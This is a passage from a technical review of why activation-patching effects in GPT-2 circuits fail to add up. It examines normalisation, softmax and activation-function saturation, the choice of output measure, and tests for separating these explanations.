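One possible source is layer normalisation. GPT-2 divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before each attention or MLP block, and again before computing the final scores. Making the stream longer in one direction therefore shrinks everything else. Suppose two components each add 2 in the direction of the answer, and the rest of the stream has length 3 at right angles to it. The normalised signal is $2/\sqrt{13} = 0.55$ with one component and $4/5 = 0.80$ with both. The insertion effects sum to 1.11 and the removal effects to 0.49, compared with a total effect of 0.80, so normalisation acts like a concave response here.

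The softmax function in attention is another source of saturation. An attention head computes a score for each position in the text, and softmax converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The slope of a weight $s$ with respect to its own score is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but about 0.01 when it is 0.99. If a head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, raising that position's score further barely changes the weights.

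Softmax can also hide a position's importance when another position would take its place. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with two positions that each have a weight of 0.5 and supply the value 1, while a third has a weight of 0 and supplies the value 0. Removing either of the first two scores moves all the attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. Removing both moves the attention to the third position and lowers the output to 0. The general formula shows why:

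$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Here $z$ is the output score, $a_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, and $g_j$ is the response of $z$ to that position's weight. If all positions with substantial weight have the same $g_j$, the differences vanish, and so does the response of $z$ to any one attention score.

Edin and colleagues then looked for this pattern in trained models. They selected attention scores whose positions contributed almost equally to the output, and found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of removing each separately. This confirms that the mechanism operates in trained models, though the researchers chose the cases because they met its condition. The mechanism also makes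 the separate effects sum to less than the joint effect, whereas in the IOI circuit they sum to more than the total effect.

Activation functions, which determine how strongly a neuron in an MLP responds to its input, can make indirect effects sum to more than the total effect. GPT-2 uses a function called GELU, which is nearly 0 for strongly negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for strongly positive ones, so it flattens when a neuron is off, not when it is strongly active. Suppose a neuron's input is −2 on the baseline prompt and two components each add 2. Inserting either component raises the neuron's output by only 0.05, but inserting both raises it by 2.00. When both are present, removing either one lowers the output by 1.95, so the removal effects sum to 3.91, almost twice the joint effect.

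Multiplication in attention can also make the effects of removing components one at a time sum to more than the effect of removing them together, even without saturation. A head computes each attention score by multiplying a query, which describes the kind of content to attend to, by a key, which describes what a position contains. In a numerical example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so the score is 180. Setting either the query or the key to zero lowers the score by 180, so the two effects sum to 360, but setting both to zero lowers it by only 180.

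If saturation makes the damage level off in the IOI circuit, it probably occurs at an intermediate step, such as the name movers' attention, rather than at a floor on the final output. Resetting head 5 of layer 5 and head 6 of layer 8 together lowers the logit difference by 1.79, about half of the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues report for the intact model. Resetting the whole circuit lowers it by much more, so the two heads interact well before the output reaches any floor.

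### Interaction as curvature

All these sources of interaction involve a response that curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this precise for the interaction between a component $M$ and everything that bypasses it:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad \bar{H} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \nabla^2 \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)\, ds\, dt$$

The vectors $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and in the bypass between the two prompts. $\Psi$ gives the output as a function of the residual stream that $M$ writes to, and $z'$ is the value of that stream on the baseline prompt. The Hessian $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, which describe how its slopes change. $\bar{H}$ is the average of the Hessian over all combinations of partial changes in $M$ and the bypass.

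The proof starts from four runs: one with neither change, one with only $M$ changed, one with only the bypass changed, and one with both changed. The interaction is the effect of changing $M$ when the bypass has also changed, minus its effect when the bypass has not. Each effect is the integral of a slope along the change in $M$, and the difference between the two slopes is the integral of the second derivative along the change in the bypass.

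In the convex example, the second derivative of $u^2$ is always 2, so the formula gives an interaction of $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ for contributions of 3 and 4. This matches the gap between $A$'s removal effect of 33 and its insertion effect of 9.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the small interactions on Winobias with an upper limit that follows directly from the formula. The limit is the product of the lengths of the two changes and the strongest curvature anywhere in the region that the partial changes cover. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the output is the sum of one part that depends only on the change in $M$ and another that depends only on the change in the bypass. A linear response meets this second condition, but so does a sum of two such parts that are each curved.

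The formula covers a component and its bypass, so it does not directly give the excess for a set of components. In a linear chain, for example, this interaction is zero for every component, although their effects still sum to more than the joint effect. But the same argument works for two heads $A$ and $B$ in one layer, since neither can feed the other. If the experimenter resets them in the changed run, then

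$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = -\,\delta_A^\top\, \bar{H}_{AB}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}_{AB}$ averages the curvature over the changes in the two heads. If the heads push in the same direction and the response is concave, the interaction is positive and the removal effects fall short.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tables contain two such pairs, both in layer 9. The main name mover, head 9, has an interaction of +0.040 with head 7 and −0.014 with head 0. These interactions are very small compared with the effects of removing head 9 (0.294) or head 7 (0.336). Neither pair shows strong saturation between heads that work side by side, though two pairs cannot represent the whole circuit.

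### What the interaction tests show

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how interaction depends on the size of a change. They took six IOI heads with different roles and gradually moved each head's output from its value on the changed prompt to its value on the baseline prompt. On average, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The formula allows this but does not require it, because a larger $\delta_M$ increases the interaction in proportion only if the average curvature stays about the same. If a head's own contribution strongly saturated the later layers, the interaction would usually bend as the contribution grew. The roughly straight lines suggest that each unit of a head's output has a fairly constant effect, and that the rest of the network determines how large this effect is. But averaging over 1,000 prompt pairs could hide sharp bends that occur at different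 points on different prompts.

The sign of the interaction depends on the head's role. The name movers' insertion effects exceed their removal effects, so their interactions with their bypasses are negative. This fits the usual picture of saturation, in which the response flattens as the signal grows. The 13 heads that detect the repeated name and pass on this information contribute most to the excess, but they show the opposite pattern, which does not fit this picture.

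The second test uses Tracr, a tool that converts short programs into working transformers. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changes in a component and its bypass therefore interact only if the same operation uses both, for instance to compare two counts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers. In 99, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

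Tracr models contain attention, so the result shows that nonlinear operations alone do not create interaction. The changes must also affect the same nonlinear operation. This has far more chances to happen in trained models, because many components write to overlapping parts of the residual stream. The small interactions in Tracr models are therefore little reason to expect small ones in GPT-2.

Neither test identifies which operation causes the interaction in a trained model. The Hessian combines the curvature of every later normalisation, softmax, multiplication and activation function, as well as any response by later heads.

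### How much normalisation contributes

Researchers have measured the contribution of normalisation more directly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation. Removing the head changes the score of the correct next word by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

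where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after removal and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale thus makes up for more than half of the lost contribution, because it amplifies everything else that supports the word.

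Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using a million tokens of text. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, removing it usually reduced the normalisation factor. This happened on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 98.75% when they used its average output, and 100% when they set it to zero.

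Across many layers, normalisation restored an average of around 30% of a removed head's direct contribution. The researchers describe this figure as a rough indication, because the fractions vary so much that they had to cap them between 0 and 100%. Separately, they give around 30% as an upper estimate of normalisation's average share of all self-repair, so most self-repair comes from elsewhere.

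Gong and colleagues checked whether normalisation explains the behaviour of GPT-2's backup name movers. They held all normalisation factors at their original values, removed the three name movers, and measured how much more each remaining head then affected the output. The backups kept 81% of the increase they showed when the factors could change. The average change for other heads went from about zero to clearly negative. A randomly chosen backup showed a larger increase than a randomly chosen other head 98.3% of the time, up from 94.1% when the factors could change.

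Normalisation therefore makes the remaining heads matter more after a removal. This pushes the sum of removal effects towards a shortfall, so normalisation is unlikely to cause the IOI circuit's excess. But Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and measured changes in the whole output distribution, so their figures do not show how much normalisation changes the sum for the 26 heads.

The final normalisation also cannot explain why resetting the heads outside the circuit raises the logit difference once the circuit itself has been reset. Starting from Wang and colleagues' average of 3.56, resetting the circuit would leave a logit difference of about −1.2, and resetting the remaining heads too would bring it to about −0.1. To account for that change by rescaling alone, the normalisation would have to shrink the logit difference about tenfold.

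### Gradients that miss saturated components

Saturation is a well-known problem for methods that estimate patching effects instead of measuring them. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching avoids this by multiplying the change in a component's activation by the gradient, the slope of the output at the activation's original value:

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

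Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ the other prompt and $L$ the output measure. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unreliable where the gradient is close to zero, because the estimate will be small however much the activation matters. *AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. It proposes recomputing the softmax exactly when patching queries and keys, and using gradients only for later steps.

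*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a more general remedy, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the square-root example, the slope at the full input of 25 is 0.1, so attribution patching estimates effects of 0.9 and 1.6 for contributions of 9 and 16. These sum to 2.5, half the joint effect of 5. Averaging the slope over the whole path gives 1.8 and 3.2, which sum to 5. But averaging does not prevent repeated counting in a chain, since each stage still receives credit for the same signal.

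Later work treats the problem as only partly solved. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that adjusts to the gradient. *Beyond Patching* (2026) again describes how a locally flat response hides important connections. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses EAP-IG on the grounds that a fully activated neuron has almost no gradient. That is true of activation functions that level off at high inputs, but GELU keeps rising, so GPT-2's neurons mainly have this problem when they are off.

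Benchmark results suggest that the corrections help. *MIB* (2025) scores methods by how well the circuits they select preserve a model's performance. The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs scores higher than ordinary attribution patching in all 11 model-task combinations, for example 1.85 against 1.20 on IOI in GPT-2. These scores don't show that saturation specifically was the problem, though, because averaging helps wherever the slope changes.

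Edin and colleagues compared several causes by correcting the gradients for softmax, normalisation and multiplication, then leaving out one correction at a time. Their score was how much a model's prediction weakened when they removed the words the method ranked most important. For yes/no questions in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the normalisation correction, but only to 0.68 without the softmax correction. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, leaving out the normalisation correction raised the score from 0.61 to 0.67, so the importance of each cause varies between models.

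### How saturation overlaps with redundancy

Saturation and redundancy overlap as explanations. An OR gate is a saturating receiver, because the first input raises its output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Redundant inputs produce an excess only if their receiver saturates. If two components carry the same signal into a linear receiver, each adds 1 and together they add 2, so there is no excess.

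Saturation differs from redundancy in that the components can carry different information. Suppose one component detects that a text mentions the Eiffel Tower and another detects that it is about the French president. Both support "Paris" as the next word. If either clue alone nearly saturates the response, the effects of inserting them separately will sum to more than the effect of inserting both, even though neither component duplicates the other. Two components that both detect the Eiffel Tower could produce the same insertion, removal and joint effects as this pair.

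The attention experiments by Edin and colleagues show how hard the two are to distinguish. The researchers describe the pattern as positions with similar information compensating for one another. But their proof requires only that the positions have equal effects on the chosen output, and they selected their cases by the same criterion. Two positions could meet it while holding quite different information.

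The name movers and the four backups that resemble them share information. If they also fed a strongly saturating receiver, removing the name movers should make these backups matter more, but three of the four barely change. Copying the same name is apparently not enough to produce a large interaction, although later heads that respond to the loss of the name movers could mask part of the interaction.

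## The case for an artefact of the measure

Redundancy, repeated counting and saturation all occur inside the network, but an interaction can also arise afterwards, when researchers convert the model's scores into the number they report. Suppose five components each add a fixed amount to the model's score for a word. Their effects add up exactly when measured on that score, but not when measured on the word's probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. When the sum differs from the joint effect, the cause may therefore be the choice of unit rather than any effect the components have on one another.

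The choice of unit can explain most of the very large neuron shortfall in the gender-bias study, but not the excess in the IOI circuit, where effects are measured as logit differences.

### One model on three scales

Suppose a model chooses between two words, and let $x$ be the first word's logit minus the second's. The first word then has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the ratio of its probability to the second word's is $e^x$. Changing the prompt makes five components each add 2 to $x$. The components do not affect one another, so $x$ rises by 10.

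| Scale | Range of $x$ | Sum of insertion effects | Sum of removal effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit difference | any | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| probability | 0 to 10 | 1.90 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| probability | −5 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| probability | −10 to 0 | 0.001 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| ratio measure | any | 32 | 95,228 | 22,025 |

Starting from a logit difference of 0, one component raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Five such gains of 0.38 sum to 1.90, but all five components together raise the probability by only almost 0.50. Starting from −5, one component raises it from 0.007 to 0.047, so five such gains sum to 0.20, while all five components together raise it by 0.99. The sum of the individual effects can therefore be larger or smaller than the total effect for the same components, depending on the logit difference on the baseline prompt.

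The ratio measure doesn't level off. Each component multiplies the ratio by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which is a small change when the ratio is low and a huge one when it is high. Insertion starts from a low ratio and removal from a high one, so the insertion effects sum to far less than the joint effect and the removal effects sum to far more.

Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They consider logits the natural unit for a transformer because its components add vectors to the residual stream and, apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference corresponds to a direction in that stream. A component that always lowers a repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the other name, whatever else the experimenter has patched. In their experience, most patching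 effects add up when measured in logits, but not when a component's output depends on the logit difference built up so far.

Statisticians also meet this problem outside neural networks. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) concerns a model of how people choose their social ties. If the randomness of a choice depends on an attribute of the possible friend, the effect of the chooser's own traits seems to interact with that attribute on the probability scale, even though the function that describes people's preferences contains no such interaction.

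### Non-additivity that a change of scale cannot remove

The IOI results use the logit difference, so the excess cannot come from converting logits to probabilities. It cannot come from averaging over prompts either, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Any curvature must come from inside the network, which includes the final normalisation.

Even the logit difference is only one possible scale, and the effects might add up on another. For a single pair of heads, such a scale often exists. For example, the removal effects of head 5 of layer 5 and head 6 of layer 8 sum to more than their joint effect, but stretching the lower part of the scale by the right amount would make them add up exactly. So anyone who calls the excess an artefact needs a reason to prefer one scale, such as Heimersheim and Nanda's argument for logits.

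The effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit changes sign once the circuit is reset. If effects added up, those heads would have the same effect whether or not the circuit was intact. Rescaling the logit difference cannot make the two effects equal, because any scale that keeps higher values above lower ones also preserves their opposite signs. The averages and confidence intervals that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report imply that the sign changes on at least a third of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the pattern does not come from mixing different prompts.

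Different results for effects of similar size on the same scale also count against an artefact. In Accordion, removing the second passes of layers 10 to 12 one at a time raises the loss by a total of 19.79 millinats, but removing them together raises it by only 3.61. For layers 7, 11 and 15, the separate effects are of similar size, but they add up almost exactly to the joint effect. Both cases use the same loss scale, so the difference must depend on the choice of layers.

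Gong and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence of this kind. The eleven name mover and backup heads have a large shortfall, while a random set of eleven heads is roughly additive. But random heads probably have small effects, and a curved scale distorts small effects less than large ones.

Some groups of heads combine almost additively when their effects are measured as changes in a raw margin rather than a probability. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) removed three groups of heads in different combinations and fitted two regressions to the change in this margin, one that assumed the groups' effects add up and one that allowed every interaction between them. The interaction terms improved the fit very little. The paper treats this as a description of how the effects combine and does not claim that the model itself consists of three separate parts.

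The sum can also fall short of the joint effect on both the logit and the probability scale. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLPs at the last word of the subject, first together and then one at a time, and compared the highest joint effect in the middle layers with the highest sum of the individual effects. Measured in probability, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Across window sizes, measures and ways of corrupting the prompt, it was typically at least 20% larger than the sum.

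Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring several layers at once may stop corrupted information from passing between them, and that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. Both explanations concern the network, not the unit of measurement.

### The ratio measure and the missing neuron effects

The scale matters much more for the gender-bias neurons. Suppose ten components contribute equally to the total effect of 92.6 for "The nurse said that", and their effects add up exactly in the logarithm of the ratio. The ratio rises by a factor of 93.6, so each component multiplies it by $93.6^{1/10} = 1.574$. On the ratio measure, inserting one component has an effect of 0.574, and the ten effects sum to 5.7, about 6% of the total. Removing the components one at a time would give a sum of about 341.

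With more components, the insertion sum falls further, towards a limit. For effects $e_i$ that add up on the logarithmic scale,

$$\sum_i \ln(1+e_i) = \ln(1+TE), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_i e_i \ge \ln(1+TE)$$

because $e_i$ is never smaller than $\ln(1+e_i)$. When thousands of neurons each contribute very little, the two sides are nearly equal. For a single prompt, perfectly additive neurons would thus produce a sum close to $\ln(1+TE)$, not close to $TE$.

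Vig and colleagues do not report effects on a logarithmic scale, but applying the formula to their average total effects gives a rough comparison:

| Version of GPT-2 | Published sum of neuron effects | $\ln(1 + \text{total effect})$ | Sum divided by logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilled | 6.8 | 4.9 | 1.39 |
| small | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.85 |
| medium | 3.5 | 4.8 | 0.73 |
| large | 2.1 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
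| XL | 2.9 | 5.4 | 0.53 |

The values in the two columns are of the same order of magnitude, whereas in the original comparison the sum was 1.3% to 5.2% of the joint effect. Most of that gap could therefore come from the ratio measure even if the neurons did not interact at all on the logarithmic scale.

The table doesn't show whether the neurons have an excess or a shortfall on that scale, because both columns are upper bounds. The published sum is at least as large as the sum of the logarithmic effects, by the inequality above, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. If two prompts have total effects of 10 and 1,000, the logarithm of one plus their average is 6.2, but the average of the logarithms of one plus each effect is 4.7.

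GPT-2's prompts vary in this way. For GPT-2 small, the two groups of stereotyped professions have average effects of 129 and 15. Taking the logarithm separately for each group lowers the figure of 4.73 to about 4.56, and the variation within each group must lower it further. Calculating how much further would require the effects for individual prompts.

The two largest models still give some reason to doubt that the neurons' effects are additive. If the effects did add up on the logarithmic scale, the average logarithm of the total change in GPT-2 large could be at most 2.1. The geometric mean of the change in the ratio would then be at most about eightfold, although its ordinary mean is 98-fold. In GPT-2 XL, the geometric mean would be at most 18-fold, although the ordinary mean is 226-fold. Such gaps require a few prompts with very large effects and many with small ones.

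The limit is even tighter because, if the effects of embedding neurons were additive, they would already account for the whole logarithmic effect. The effects of neurons in later layers would add to that sum unless they cancelled out.

### Why the attention heads looked additive

For small effects, the ratio measure and the logarithm nearly agree, since $\ln(1+e) \approx e - e^2/2$. The average total effect on the filtered Winobias sentences in GPT-2 small is 0.249, and $\ln(1.249)$ is 0.222. If many heads carried all of this effect in small, logarithmically additive steps in one direction, their individual effects on the ratio measure would sum to about 11% less than the joint effect. The same calculation for the profession prompts gives a shortfall of 96%. Heads and neurons could therefore combine in the same way and still produce very different shortfalls in the two experiments.

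However, the size of the effects is only part of the explanation. In GPT-2 XL, the total effect on Winobias is 1.05, and more than half of it passes through the heads. Many small steps that add on the logarithmic scale would produce a shortfall of roughly 20% to 32% in this case, yet the largest gap in any of the five models is 11.3%. The gap may be smaller because a few heads carry most of the effect, leaving fewer steps to compound. Alternatively, interactions between the heads may offset part of the distortion.

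### Whether four measures settle the matter

To check whether their results depended on the measure, Vig and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis with three other measures. All three first rescale the probabilities of the two candidate words so that they sum to 1. The normalised difference is the change in the gap between the two probabilities. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from one word to the other. The relative $\ell_\infty$ metric is the logarithm of the largest factor by which either probability changes. They conclude that their results are robust to the choice of measure.

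That conclusion concerns where the effects lie and how large the total is. The paper's appendix on alternative measures repeats the maps of single-head effects, the plots of effects by layer and the tables of total effects. With those measures, larger models still tend to show more bias, and the same regions of the network still stand out, though less sharply. The appendix does not repeat the comparison between summed and joint effects for either neurons or heads.

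The four measures need not agree on that comparison. Take the ten components from the nurse example again, each of which multiplies the ratio by 1.574:

| Measure | Sum of insertion effects | Joint effect | Sum divided by joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| logarithm of the ratio | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.00 |
| ratio measure | 5.7 | 92.6 | 0.06 |
| normalised difference | 1.16 | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| total variation | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
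| relative $\ell_\infty$ | 3.86 | 2.52 | 1.53 |

The relative $\ell_\infty$ metric turns the shortfall into an excess. The probability of "he" is low at first, so a small gain changes it by a large factor, while later gains change it by small factors because it is already high. All five rows describe the same ten components, and all four published measures would rank those components equally. Agreement about which components matter therefore does not show whether their effects add up.

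Total variation and the relative $\ell_\infty$ metric are also unsigned, so a component that strengthens the stereotype gets a positive effect, just like one that weakens it. Opposing effects then add up instead of cancelling, and their sum can exceed the total effect even when every component acts independently.

### Opposing components and selective sums

Some components oppose the rest, such as the IOI circuit's two negative name movers, whose insertion effects are −0.8 and −1.6. A sum that omits such effects, or counts them as positive, can exceed the joint effect without any interaction. The published values for the 26 heads show how much the rule matters:

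| Rule for adding the effects of the 26 heads | Insertion | Removal | Removal sum divided by joint effect (4.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep all signs | 3.51 | 5.66 | 1.19 |
| add only positive effects | 6.52 | 8.59 | 1.81 |
| add absolute values | 9.53 | 11.53 | 2.43 |

Only the first row compares matching quantities. Selecting the highest-scoring heads has a similar result. The ten largest removal effects among all 144 heads sum to 6.95, almost twice the effect of resetting every head (3.68), but that comparison uses two different sets of heads.

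Summing absolute values also accumulates noise. GPT-2 small has 9,984 neurons, counting the embedding and all 12 layers. Suppose none of them had any effect, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001. The signed sum would usually lie within 0.2 of zero. The positive values alone would sum to about 4.0, as much as the published sum for the real neurons, and the absolute values would sum to about 8.0.

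Taking absolute values prompt by prompt before averaging causes the same inflation. For 22 of the 26 IOI heads, the standard deviation of the insertion effect across prompt pairs exceeds the size of its mean. Head 0 of layer 3 has an average insertion effect of 0.000, but its average absolute effect would be about 0.12 if the effects were normally distributed.

A measure can also suppress negative effects that the researcher didn't choose to omit. Zhang and Nanda searched for important IOI heads by inserting each head's output into a run on a prompt with the two names' roles reversed, and measuring the change in the right name's probability. That probability averaged 0.03 before the insertion, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 10 in layer 11, a negative name mover, lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of their threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. When they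 replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and they found neither negative name mover. They found both heads in both cases when they measured the logit difference instead.

This floor can itself create an excess. Suppose two independent components change the logit difference by +3 and −3 from a baseline of −5. On the logit scale, their effects sum to 0, which is also their joint effect. On the probability scale, the first adds 0.113 and the second subtracts only 0.006, so their effects sum to 0.106, but their joint effect is still 0.

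Heimersheim and Nanda call negative components an unsolved problem for judging circuits, since a circuit that leaves them out can seem to perform better than the full model. They mention a partial remedy from other researchers, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the original. Because it penalises changes in both directions, its values do not add up when components oppose each other. If two components add 2 and −2 to a logit difference that ends at 0, removing either one alone gives a divergence of 0.43. These sum to 0.87, but removing both components gives a divergence of 0.

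Accordion's loss could hide the same pattern. For example, two second passes might change the score of the correct word by +2 and −2 respectively on half of all tokens, and by −2 and +2 on the other half. If the correct word competes with one other word and their scores are equal when both passes run, removing either pass alone raises the average loss by 0.43 nats, because the loss rises more on the tokens where the pass helped than it falls on the others. Removing both leaves the loss unchanged. The second removal therefore reverses the increase caused by the first, as happens in Accordion with the odd- and even-numbered repetitions, although the two passes act independently on the logits.

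Nobody has shown that Accordion's second passes oppose one another in this way, because the published results for these removals give only the loss. If they do, the scale explains how their opposition becomes an excess, but not why neighbouring layers would oppose one another when widely spaced ones do not. If they push in the same direction instead, the curve of the loss works against an excess, because each further removal raises the loss more than the last.

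### Choosing a measure

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and generally advise against probability. The logit difference detects negative components and excludes heads that raise the scores of all names equally, which a measure based on one name's score or probability would include.

Their factual-recall experiment shows how much the choice of measure can alter sums of effects. They added up the effects of MLPs over all layers, once for the last word of the subject and once for its middle words. When they corrupted the prompt by substituting a similar subject, the first sum was 4.33 times the second in probability but only 1.22 times in logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last word had the larger sum in probability but the middle words had the larger sum in logit difference.

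The logit difference can mislead too, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so any patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference by making that answer less likely. Suppose the baseline is −4 and each of three patches disrupts the model enough to bring it to 0. Their individual effects sum to 12, but patching all three together may still only bring the logit difference to 0, an effect of 4. This is unlikely to explain the IOI excess, because the largest effect of removing a single head there is 1.21, far less than the whole logit difference.

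To detect such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the scores of the individual answers and calculating several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. One option is the log probability of the correct answer, but it hardly changes once that answer is very likely. When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) follows this advice. It patched all 36 layers of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 160 prompt pairs, and it reports the logit difference alongside the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. It rescales each measure so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 or −1 is full recovery. This puts the measures on a common range, but it cannot make non-additive effects additive, because it only divides each measure by a constant.

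*Slaying the Hydra* scores whole sets of components instead of adding up the effects of single ones. The user must still choose whether to measure effects by removal, insertion, or a soft minimum of the two, which is high only for sets that score well on both.

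## Tests that separate the explanations

Comparing the summed effects with the joint effect once cannot identify the cause of an excess, because several causes give the same two numbers. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter can reverse the direction of patching, change the output measure, patch at partial strength, hold later components fixed, or remove other components first. Researchers have run versions of most of these tests on the IOI circuit, usually to find or rank heads rather than to explain an excess.

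### What each explanation predicts

The table below applies to two components that push the output in the same direction. "Additive" means the separate effects sum to the joint effect. Pinning a component means holding it at its value from the unpatched run, so that it cannot change when an earlier component does.

| Cause | Insertion | Removal | Removal, later component pinned | Removal by a very small amount | Removal, output rescaled |
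|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies (OR gate) | excess | shortfall | shortfall | almost no effect | shortfall |
| Dormant backup | additive | shortfall | additive | shortfall | shortfall |
| Joint necessity (AND gate) | shortfall | excess | excess | additive | excess |
| Chain | excess | excess | additive | excess | excess |
| Saturating response | excess | shortfall | shortfall | additive | additive if the curve is the last step |
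| Damage that levels off | shortfall | excess | excess | additive | additive if the curve is the last step |
| Artefact of the measure | either | either | same as without pinning | additive | additive |

Pinning distinguishes a chain from joint necessity, which removal alone cannot do. If $A$ acts only through $B$, resetting $A$ while $B$ is pinned has no effect. Resetting $B$ still has its full effect, so the sum of the individual effects falls from 2 to 1 and matches the joint effect. In a parallel AND gate, both components are necessary but neither responds to the other, so pinning changes nothing and the sum still exceeds the joint effect.

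This gives a way to divide a measured excess into two parts. For each component in the set, the experimenter resets that component and pins the later members of the set. Adding up these effects gives a pinned sum, and

$$\text{summed} - \text{joint} = (\text{summed} - \text{pinned sum}) + (\text{pinned sum} - \text{joint})$$

The first bracket is the influence that tested components exert through one another. The second is zero in a linear network, because pinning counts each route only once, at the last tested component on it. Any nonzero value must therefore come from a nonlinear response. Computing the pinned sum for the 26 IOI heads and 1,000 prompt pairs would take 26,000 extra runs and would show how much of the excess of 0.91 comes from repeated counting. But pinning also stops self-repair, which hides effects instead of repeating them, so the first bracket is the net effect of repeated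 counting and self-repair.

Some causes are hard to separate even with all five tests. Redundant copies and a saturating response differ only in extreme cases, because an OR gate is itself a saturating response. Joint necessity and damage that levels off overlap in the same way. To find out whether two components carry the same information, the experimenter has to vary the prompt and check whether both still respond.

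An artefact of the measure can also be indistinguishable from saturation in the network's final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because the softmax can be defined as part of either the model or the measure.

### Reversing the direction and changing the scale

The test in both directions is only half complete for the IOI circuit, because the joint insertion effect of the 26 heads is unknown. Measuring it would take one more patched run per prompt pair.

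The baseline prompt also matters. If all names are redrawn, insertion has little effect even when the heads form a chain, because the baseline prompt contains neither original name. A better baseline would be "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to", which contains both names but repeats "Mary" instead of "John". Inserting one of the heads that detect the repeated name should then push the output noticeably towards "Mary" if those heads form a chain with the S-inhibition heads, but should do little if the heads work in parallel and all are necessary.

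With other baselines, the relevant heads can rank too low to be noticed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names throughout the prompt, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by removal effect. One of them, head 5 of layer 5, ranks second when all names are redrawn. The original and swapped prompts both contain a repeated name, so the outputs of heads that detect repetition change less between them.

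Removal and insertion results are less correlated in larger models. Their rank correlation on IOI falls from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and on the year-completion task it falls from 0.513 to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the excess by removal in GPT-2 small, so their result is a poor guide to what insertion would show in a larger model.

Changing the output measure requires almost no extra computation, because researchers can calculate several measures from the same runs. A scale that makes effects add often exists for a single pair of heads, so a good test would choose the scale using half of the measured pairs and check whether it also makes the effects add for the other half.

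### Patching at partial strength

Instead of replacing a component's value completely, the experimenter can move it part of the way:

$$M_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,M(a) + \alpha\,M(a')$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the component keeps its value from the changed prompt, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has its baseline value. Measuring the output at several values of $\alpha$ shows how it responds as the component moves between the two. For an excess, the ratio of the summed effect to the joint effect is informative when all the components move by the same $\alpha$.

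Three simple models all have an excess at full strength but behave differently as the changes get smaller. The first multiplies its two inputs, making it a smooth version of an AND gate. The second squares the sum of two contributions, 3 and 4. The third is a chain in which $A$ acts only through $B$.

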